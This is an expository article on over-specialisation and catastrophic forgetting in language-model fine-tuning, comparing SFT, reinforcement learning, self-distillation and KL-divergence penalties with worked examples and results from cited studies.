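# Over-specialisation in fine-tuning and self-distillation as a counterweight

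## Fine-tuning, distillation and the distance between two models

Fine-tuning is the further training of a working language model to make it better at a particular task, such as answering clinical questions or calling software tools. It usually uses far less text than went into building the model. Fine-tuning often weakens the model's other abilities, because it changes weights on which they also depend. Over-specialisation occurs when a model improves on the narrow task but loses other abilities, or applies habits learned from the task where they do not belong. Self-distillation, one family of countermeasures, trains the model to match the outputs of a teacher that is a copy or version of the model itself.

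The problem is older than language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts how Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the addition facts involving 1, and then the facts involving 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, and to zero by fifteen. The network forgot because everything it learned shared a single set of weights, which is also what lets such networks generalise. Many early remedies tried to keep the network's internal patterns for different items from overlapping. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, instead recorded the old network's predictions and trained the network to keep reproducing them while it learned a new task. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) credits them with bringing distillation into this field.

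### What fine-tuning changes

A language model takes text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write an answer, software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that after "The weather tomorrow will be" a model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6, "cloudy" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1. (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.) Fine-tuning changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights.

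Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference answers token by token. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reference token. If that token is "sunny" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. It falls to 0.11 once training has raised the probability to 0.9. The loss is the same however the remaining 0.1 is divided between "cloudy" and "cold", so SFT by itself does nothing to preserve the model's earlier estimate of the alternatives. It can even make correct answers less likely if they are missing from the training data. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. Some hands have several solutions, but SFT rewards only the ones in the training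 data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the reference answer with a score. The model generates several answers, a checker or judge scores each one, and the update makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two objectives. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability for answer y to prompt x and the answers come from an outside source. RL minimises the average of −A(x,y) · log π(y|x) over answers the model has just generated. A is the advantage, the answer's reward relative to other answers to the same prompt. Because A can be negative, RL can push probability away from bad answers in a way SFT cannot.

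### Over-specialisation and overfitting

A model overfits when it fits its training examples at the expense of new examples of the same task. The loss on the training set keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises. Over-specialisation can happen without this pattern, so a developer who watches only the usual validation curve can miss it. In the card game used by Jin and colleagues, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of wider ability. As SFT went on, the loss on held-out hands under the training rule kept falling and accuracy there kept rising, while accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then declined.

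Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) report a cruder case in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its outputs were "True" or "False" when it was prompted to translate into German.

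To test what the model was learning at that stage, they shuffled the labels at random, which left only the answer format to learn, and compared the resulting weight updates with the real ones. The two updates pointed in nearly the same direction at the first step (a cosine similarity close to 1), but the similarity fell to about 0.2 by step 400, which suggests that the model was mostly learning format early in training. When Wang and colleagues had a small, removable set of extra parameters learn the format first, the model kept much more of its performance on other tasks, so at least part of the apparent loss came from the learned format interfering with abilities the model still had. Jin and colleagues use "over-specialisation" only for this spread of format, while the broader usage also includes lost abilities.

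Forgetting is the measured drop, after fine-tuning, in abilities the model already had, and retention is its opposite. Researchers usually measure both with general benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Common choices are HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common-sense inference, MMLU for academic and professional subjects, TruthfulQA for popular misconceptions, IFEval for instruction-following that a program can check, and HumanEval for short programs. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) defines retention as the average change over five such tests and pairs it with acquisition, the accuracy gained on the new task. Both measures are needed because a model can retain everything by learning nothing. *RL's Razor* compared SFT with RL by training dozens of models under different settings and measuring how much each method retained at a given level of new-task accuracy.

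Average scores can obscure large differences between tests, though. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, its mean score on six general tests fell by about 4 points from its best checkpoint. Its IFEval score fell by 9 points, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by less than 1.5. A low score also does not prove that a model has lost an ability. French describes early networks that failed on every old item and then relearned them very quickly, although later work found cases where the damage was more severe.

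### The two jobs of a teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and used it to compress large networks into small ones. They trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every answer, because those given to wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

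In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

Self-distillation is distillation in which the teacher is a copy or version of the student. It began as a way to get better models. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) reported that students outperformed teachers with exactly the same design. Self-distillation can also be used to counter over-specialisation. The teacher can then help the student keep its old behaviour or learn new behaviour, and these two roles are easy to confuse.

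In Learning without Forgetting, Li and Hoiem used the teacher only to preserve performance on the old task. They took an image classifier trained on a large task, such as naming 365 kinds of scene, and trained it on a new one, such as telling bird species apart, without access to the old pictures. First they ran each bird photograph through the original network and recorded its probabilities for the scene labels. Then they trained on the sum of two losses, one for wrong bird labels and one for any departure from the recorded scene probabilities. Plain fine-tuning on birds lowered scene accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 3.8 for Learning without Forgetting and 1.5 for joint training that mixed the old pictures back in. On birds, the method scored one point below plain fine-tuning, but on most other pairs of tasks it did slightly better on the new task.

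How well the frozen copy preserved the old task depended on the training images. When the new task was handwritten digits and the old one was ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, Learning without Forgetting lost about 7 points on the old task, while joint training lost almost nothing. A frozen copy constrains the student only on the inputs used in training, and its outputs on handwritten digits carry little information about how it tells one breed of dog from another.

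A teacher of this kind can't teach the new task. A student that matched it perfectly would have learned nothing new, and whatever Li and Hoiem's network knew about birds came from the labels. To teach new behaviour, a teacher needs an advantage over the student, and when the two are the same model, extra information can provide one. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model a question and an expert demonstration, and trained a second copy, which saw only the question, to match the first. The first copy is an informed teacher, and papers call the material hidden from the student privileged context. The demonstration gave the teacher a large advantage on a test of tool use, where the model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the demonstration in its prompt.

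An informed teacher also helps preserve old behaviour, since it is the same model and its answers tend to stay close to the model's usual ones. But a loss that measures only distance from the informed teacher has no separate term for preserving that behaviour. *iSDFT* (2026) explains geometrically that the student's best solution at each token is to match the teacher exactly, so this loss chooses maximum plasticity, putting learning ahead of retention.

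It also matters whether the teacher's weights are frozen or moving. A moving teacher usually follows an exponential moving average of the student's weights. After each update, it shifts a set fraction of the way toward the student's current weights, which is one hundredth of the gap at a rate of 0.01. It can therefore inherit the student's forgetting as well as its learning. One method, SR-OPSD, uses both a moving teacher that tracks learning and a frozen one that provides a fixed reference. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that the frozen teacher helped with one distance measure and hurt with another.

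### KL divergence and its two directions

All of these methods need a number for how far apart two models are. The obvious candidate is the difference between their weights. Li and Hoiem tried penalising that and found that matching outputs worked better; they suspected that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in what the network outputs. The standard measure on outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

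KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over every token a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on which distribution comes first. In distillation, forward KL is KL(teacher‖student) and reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher). When the model as it stood before fine-tuning is the reference, forward KL is KL(original‖tuned) and reverse KL is KL(tuned‖original).

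Take the weather model again, and suppose that fine-tuning on holiday brochures has moved it from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

| Token | Original | Tuned | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.243 | +0.365 |
| cloudy | 0.3 | 0.05 | +0.538 | −0.090 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.069 | −0.035 |
| Sum | | | about 0.36 nats | about 0.24 nats |

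Most of the forward KL figure comes from "cloudy", which had substantial probability under the original model and has almost none under the tuned one. Forward KL penalises the tuned model for giving too little probability to options that were likely under the original. The reverse figure comes from "sunny", which the tuned model makes more likely than the original did, because reverse KL penalises putting probability where the original would put little.

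The gap between forward and reverse KL widens at the extremes. If the tuned model moved to (0.95, 0, 0.05), forward KL would be infinite, because one option now has zero probability, while reverse KL would be only about 0.40. Song and Zheng illustrate the same asymmetry with a teacher whose distribution has two humps and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL stretches the student's hump across both and puts a good deal of probability in the empty middle, whereas minimising reverse KL places it over one hump and leaves the other uncovered.

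SFT fits the same scheme because, as Zuin and colleagues point out, it amounts to minimising forward KL from a teacher that assigns probability 1 to the reference token and 0 to every other token. Ordinary distillation instead uses a teacher model's full distribution as the target.

A distance in nats means little without its direction and the text used to measure it. In the tool-use experiment, the reverse-direction distance from the original model was 0.68 nats for the informed teacher and 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations. Such distances track forgetting, and trainers can also add them to the loss as a penalty.

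### On-policy and off-policy text

A language model's predictions depend on the text so far, so the comparison between teacher and student depends on whose text they are continuing. Text is on-policy when the current student generated it, and off-policy when it comes from another source, such as a human expert, the teacher or an older version of the student. SFT on reference answers is off-policy, while RL in its standard form is on-policy.

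Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses chess to compare three ways of training a model. Learning from a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a beginner rarely reaches. RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while a coach grades every move. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher model scores each token.

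The grandmaster problem has a mathematical version. If a student errs at a small rate ε on the expert's text, its total error over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case, because each mistake leads to contexts it wasn't trained on. Song and Zheng explain that feedback on the student's own text slows this growth if the teacher knows how to recover from the student's mistakes. But if the text starts badly enough, even a capable teacher may give misleading guidance.

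On-policy distillation is already common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) names Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it. The Qwen team reports that a small model trained this way scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 hours of processor time, while RL reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these figures.

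Reverse KL suits on-policy text because the student's own samples are enough to estimate it. In the weather example, the estimate averages the logarithm of the ratio of each token's tuned probability to its original one, using tokens drawn from the tuned model. "Sunny" gives 0.41, "cloudy" −1.79 and "cold" −0.69, and over many draws the average approaches 0.24. Thinking Machines Lab uses the negative of each token's log ratio as its reward. Relying on samples has a drawback when the student must learn something new from the teacher, because a token that the student almost never produces is almost never corrected. Comparing the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position avoids this, and it works with either direction of KL.

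The direction of the KL and the source of the text are therefore separate choices, although papers often bundle them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL on the student's own text, but found that forward KL worked best in practice. Zuin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the literature to this bundling, because most studies vary one choice, fix the others more or less arbitrarily, and test on their own task.

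## What narrow fine-tuning erodes and what predicts the loss

Fine-tuning erodes some of a model's abilities more than others. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on 5,000 synthetic news passages and retested them on seven general benchmarks. Most of the damage was to instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Models acquire these skills mainly in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

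| Test | After pretraining | After post-training | After fine-tuning on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
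| MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

The mathematics score ended below that of the raw pretrained model. Across the seven tests, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 for this model and at 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 for the other three. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained score, which inflates the correlation somewhat. But the pattern also held where post-training had lowered a score. Qwen3-8B fell from 56.5 to 47.4 on BIG-Bench Hard after post-training, and fine-tuning on the news passages raised it to 53.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pretrained behaviour.

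*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar tendency for individual examples. The researchers fine-tuned the assistant version of OLMo-2, a public 7-billion-parameter model, on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, then checked 50,000 of the examples used to train it as an assistant. The better the pretrained model had already predicted an example, the less the chemistry training damaged performance on it.

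As with the early networks French describes, a lower score can make the loss look larger than it is. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the fast suppression of behaviour from a much slower change in the model's internal representations. A model can therefore fail a question while still retaining the information needed to answer it.

### How training on one task reaches the others

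A model's outputs all depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely also shifts the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. How far they shift depends partly on what the model is trained to do. For most tasks, many different probability distributions over answers would get a perfect score. A correct solution to a mathematics problem, for example, can be terse or wordy. SFT pulls the model toward the demonstrator's distribution, including habits that don't affect whether the answer is right.

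*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses forgetting in a very simple model, a classifier that outputs a single token. Several tokens count as correct, and the demonstrator favours some of them. Fitting that preference can shift the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers and spoil predictions it learned earlier, even when every demonstration is correct. An idealised form of reward training treats all the correct tokens alike and avoids this problem, provided the classifier starts with no preference among them.

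In real training data, the pull is strongest where the model assigns high probability to one token and the reference answer has another. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls these tokens "confident conflicts". They form a sizeable cluster in SFT data, whereas text generated by the model itself consists mostly of tokens it gave a high probability or tokens at positions where its predictions were uncertain. Leaving the conflicting tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

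Forgetting also depends on how closely the demonstrator's style matches the student's. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models trained on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot across many more tests than Qwen3-14B, which the paper attributes to the closer match between the two Qwen models. Another possible reason is that only the Gemma model had already been through post-training, so, on Padmanabhan and colleagues' evidence, it had more fragile skills to lose.

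SFT on new data alone has no term that protects the old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model whose output mixes an old behaviour, with share β, and a new one, with share 1 − β. The SFT loss is KL(new‖mixture), which rises with β and reaches zero only at β = 0, so training to the optimum removes the old behaviour. In this model the two behaviours compete for the same probability, whereas a real language model has some protection because the prompt usually indicates which behaviour is wanted.

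### Distance on the new task as a predictor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of training method. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation and measured how well it could still open and close drawers.

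SFT and RL used the same prompts. For mathematics, the researchers sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and kept one that reached the right final answer as the reference solution. For RL on the language tasks, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

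The curve for each method traced the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and performance on older abilities across all settings tested. The RL curves were almost flat, meaning older abilities changed little as new-task accuracy rose. The SFT curves fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss of older abilities. On chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the older abilities at modest new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy approached its maximum. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher general scores but showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

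Training language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task called ParityMNIST. It uses pictures of handwritten digits, but any label of the right parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 may be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They first trained a small network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another drew even labels from 0 and 4 and odd labels from 1 and 5. RL rewarded any label of the right parity.

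With about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when they plotted it against KL(original‖tuned), measured on the digits. The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between digits and clothing, yet both lay on this curve. A quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models the figure was 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy. Other candidates did worse in the toy:

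| Change measured after fine-tuning | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 and L2 | 0.52 and 0.55 |

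Models sometimes forgot a lot after small weight changes and nothing after large ones. Changing fewer weights also did not explain why RL forgets less. RL's sparse updates came from bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds very small changes away. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed identically.

To test whether distance causes forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the distance while keeping the training method fixed. For each picture they calculated an "oracle" distribution, which always gives a label of the right parity but otherwise stays as close as possible to the original network's output, and drew SFT labels from it. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. Rescaling the even labels to 0.2 each makes the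 answer always correct and moves the output by only 0.11 nats, measured as KL(tuned‖original). Labelling every even digit 0 is equally correct but moves it by 1.71 nats. The network trained by SFT on oracle labels forgot less than the one trained by RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network also matched that network's trade-off, so at least in this toy task, the target distribution mattered more than the algorithm.

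### Why reward training stays close without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends to find the successful solution nearest the original model even if nothing in the loss mentions distance. Take a prompt with a set S of correct answers, and let π(S) be the probability that the model π gives one of them. Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers produces the distribution π(·|S). It has the model's own probabilities on S, scaled up to sum to 1, and wrong answers drop to zero. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

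KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π(·|S)) − log π(S).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first term is zero only when q equals π(·|S). So filtering the model's own answers gives the nearest distribution that is always right. In the example with the picture of a 4, π(S) is 0.9 and the minimum distance is −log 0.9, or about 0.11 nats.

An RL update with rewards of 0 and 1 then moves the model toward this filtered distribution q, because its gradient points the same way as the gradient that reduces KL(q‖π). The next round filters the updated model's answers and repeats the process. The theorem states that, under suitable conditions, these alternating steps converge to

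π† = arg min KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the original model and the minimum runs over every always-correct distribution the model can represent.

The theorem requires that the possible models form an exponential family and that at least one of them always be correct. Each update must also come close enough to the best fit to q that the errors add up to a finite total. Neural networks do not generally form such a family, and an ordinary update takes a single gradient step toward q, so Shenfeld and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of a bias seen in practice.

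The theorem also uses KL(tuned‖original), the reverse of the best predictor of forgetting, KL(original‖tuned). The reversal is necessary because an always-correct model gives wrong answers zero probability, which makes KL(original‖tuned) infinite if the original model gave them any. The difference matters little in the toy setting, where both orders predicted forgetting well.

A larger gap is that the theorem covers only the new task. A nearby solution on digits has been observed to also preserve what the network knows about clothing, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for this. The closest they came to one was finding that individual training steps that moved the digit outputs further tended to point more directly toward higher loss on clothing.

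RL trains on the model's own answers and pushes probability away from bad ones, and either difference from SFT could produce the bias. To separate them, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on chemistry with four methods. GRPO has both features and SFT has neither. A simplified version of REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, learned only from the model's own correct answers, while SimPO learned from good and bad answers written by other models. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. The on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, also reached the same accuracy as the other two while staying closer to the original model.

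### Fresh data, selective updates or a near target

Two other groups found the same advantage for RL at about the same time and explained it differently. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the others by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the general-knowledge score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on the others.

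They then removed features of GRPO one at a time. Models trained without the KL penalty forgot no more than before, except when Llama learned instruction-following. Models trained with plain REINFORCE, which does not compare each answer with a group average, learned less but forgot almost as little. They therefore attributed the low forgetting to on-policy data.

On-policy RL minimises reverse KL to the ideal policy. Chen and colleagues tested whether this makes a model forget old behaviour quickly, as might be expected because reverse KL favours one peak of a distribution over the others. They used bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model could form only one peak, it did forget more under reverse KL: by the time it had gained 0.9 of the overlap with the new curve, it had lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old, against 0.64 under forward KL. When the model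 could form two peaks, training with reverse KL moved the spare one onto the new task and left the old one nearly intact, while training with forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap. However, the forward run needed a learning rate 15 times higher, because it never learned the new task at the rate used for reverse KL. The model also began to forget under reverse KL when the new task was far enough away.

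The most informative comparison varied how recently the model had generated its training data. In "Self-SFT", the original model answered every training question, the researchers kept the correct answers, and the model trained on those for two epochs (full passes through the data). This caused severe forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. When the model instead generated new answers at the start of each epoch, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

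This doesn't fit a simple reading of *RL's Razor*. Correct answers from the original model are samples from the filtered distribution that, by the theorem, is nearest to that model. Yet the distance from the original to the trained model was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. This is likely because Self-SFT used at most five answers per question and a high learning rate, so the model could fit those particular answers and drift away from the distribution that produced them. A nearby target helps only if training reaches it, and fresh samples make that easier because they reveal where the current model has drifted.

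Chen and colleagues think it is essential to update the training data as the model changes. Shenfeld and colleagues think the final model matters most, and that on-policy data is one way to reach a good one. The oracle labels support the second view, since they were fixed in advance and still beat RL. Chen and colleagues' own results also partly support it, because SFT on answers saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL did.

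In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, task scores had fallen from their peaks by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, which was not one of the seven tasks, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered it to 33.2%, so training in sequence was not the main cause of the drop.

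Removing the KL penalty left average accuracy on the seven tasks almost unchanged, at 59.5% against 60.0%, but it made training unstable, and the researchers had to restart some tasks from earlier checkpoints. Removing step-by-step reasoning also made little difference. Lai and colleagues credit selective updates instead. If every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, each answer's advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't change the model. GRPO therefore doesn't update the model on prompts it already answers reliably or cannot yet answer at all, whereas SFT pushes it toward the reference answer every time.

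Other results fit this explanation poorly. REINFORCE without a group comparison keeps updating on prompts that the model always answers correctly, yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts on which the model never succeeded before training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Lai and colleagues describe their explanation as empirically motivated and not formally proven.

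A simpler possible explanation is that GRPO changed the model less. It raised accuracy on questions about pathology images from 21.8% to 41.3%, while SFT reached 62.2%. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times as high.

Reward training does not always protect old abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) studied a method that makes random changes to the weights and moves toward those that earn more reward. The trained model drifted steadily from the original and lost accuracy on common-sense inference, while GRPO preserved it. In robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that low forgetting depended on combining a large pretrained model, on-policy RL, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network.

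### Tests of the KL relation on language models

Evidence that KL(original‖tuned) predicts forgetting is weaker in other language models than the toy experiment would suggest. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. Most of that correlation came from GRPO, which had low KL and little forgetting. Among the SFT runs, those with higher KL often did not forget more. For the small Llama on general knowledge, training on a larger model's answers produced a higher KL than Self-SFT (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6).

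Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the relation on two models, each trained on either the news passages or biomedical documents. On the news passages, all four correlations between KL and forgetting were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative:

| Model and training text | Forgetting on IFEval | Forgetting on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
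| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The biomedical training also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation to predict. The results do not reproduce a strong relation, but they are much too noisy to establish a negative one.

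Some apparent counterexamples to the proposed law measure something else. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that an RL model retained more than an SFT model despite a larger KL from the original. But the paper measured KL on the old tasks, while the law concerns the new one, and its RL run began from the SFT model. The paper's explanation is that RL disturbs less of the model's internal machinery. The RL model still used about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the SFT model. In *CRAFT* (2026), forgetting fell as KL rose across 11 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.65. But the method deliberately gives a smaller weight to tasks that drift further, and forgetting followed that weight.

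Two small comparisons give stronger evidence that distance alone does not determine forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used maximum mean discrepancy, a different measure of the distance between two sets of outputs. An SFT run and an on-policy distillation run drifted by almost the same amount (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distillation run retained 95%. In the study of evolutionary strategies, KL tracked forgetting under evolutionary strategies but not under GRPO, whose old-task accuracy stayed stable over a broad range of distances.

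The evidence that distance predicts forgetting comes mainly from comparing runs that moved very different distances. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT moved a small mathematics model furthest and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO moved it little and caused little forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) ran the widest test, covering 48 fine-tuning settings with different data, learning rates and numbers of trainable weights. Most ended at a KL of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Beyond 0.3, the model's helpfulness score collapsed. KL seems useful for detecting when a run has gone too far, but much less reliable for ranking runs that moved a similar distance.

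### How much of the gap is the learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) question whether SFT has to cause so much forgetting. They reran settings in which earlier studies had reported heavy forgetting, varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update). When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use, the gentler of two SFT configurations scored 1.03 points lower on the task, roughly one question on a 97-question test, but retained 9.27 points more on a broad set of older abilities.

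They also retested Chen and colleagues' worst case, the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on general knowledge, and found that a gentler SFT configuration matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. When they used SFT to train a model on chemistry and then on tool use, changing only the settings for the second task let the model keep what it had learned from the first.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but Self-SFT then fell short on the new task even after more epochs. Joshi and colleagues lowered the batch size as well as the learning rate, which gives the model more updates in each pass through the data, so many small steps can replace fewer large ones. *RL's Razor* tested SFT at a range of learning rates in its language-model experiments, but none below 0.00001.

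The learning rate also made a large difference in Padmanabhan and colleagues' results. Choosing one that limited forgetting raised their fine-tuned Qwen model's IFEval score from 65.8 to 76.7 and its mathematics score from 24.5 to 45.2, but lowered its score on the news questions from 40.9 to 36.3. The training data matter as well. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT could generalise as well as RL, given enough training answers from a suitable source.

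These findings weaken the claim that off-policy data must cause severe forgetting. They are consistent with distance as a predictor, since smaller steps probably leave the model closer to where it began. They also raise the standard for any remedy, including self-distillation, because a method that beats SFT tuned only for the new task may do no better than SFT with a lower learning rate.

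## Penalising distance from the original model

Lowering the learning rate limits drift only indirectly. A trainer can also penalise drift itself, by keeping a frozen copy of the original model, running both models on the same text and adding the distance between their outputs to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(original‖tuned).

The weight λ (α or β in some papers) sets how strongly the penalty pulls the model towards the original. The frozen copy serves only to preserve old behaviour, as in Li and Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting*. Their network had separate outputs for the old and new tasks. But in a language model the penalty and the fine-tuning loss act on the same outputs, as Daras, Papachristou and colleagues point out in *Ambient LLMs* (2026), so the two can conflict directly.

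### The optimum for one token

At one position in a training text, let p₀ be the original model's distribution over the next token, p the tuned model's, and q the target, which gives the reference token a probability of 1. The cross-entropy loss is −Σ q(a) log p(a). The part of the penalty that depends on p is −λ Σ p₀(a) log p(a). Together they make

−Σ [q(a) + λp₀(a)] log p(a),

which is smallest when p is proportional to the bracket. The bracket sums to 1 + λ over all tokens, so the optimum is

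p = (q + λp₀) / (1 + λ).

This is a weighted average of the reference answer and the original model. In the weather example, the original model's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the reference token is "cold".

| λ | sunny | cloudy | cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
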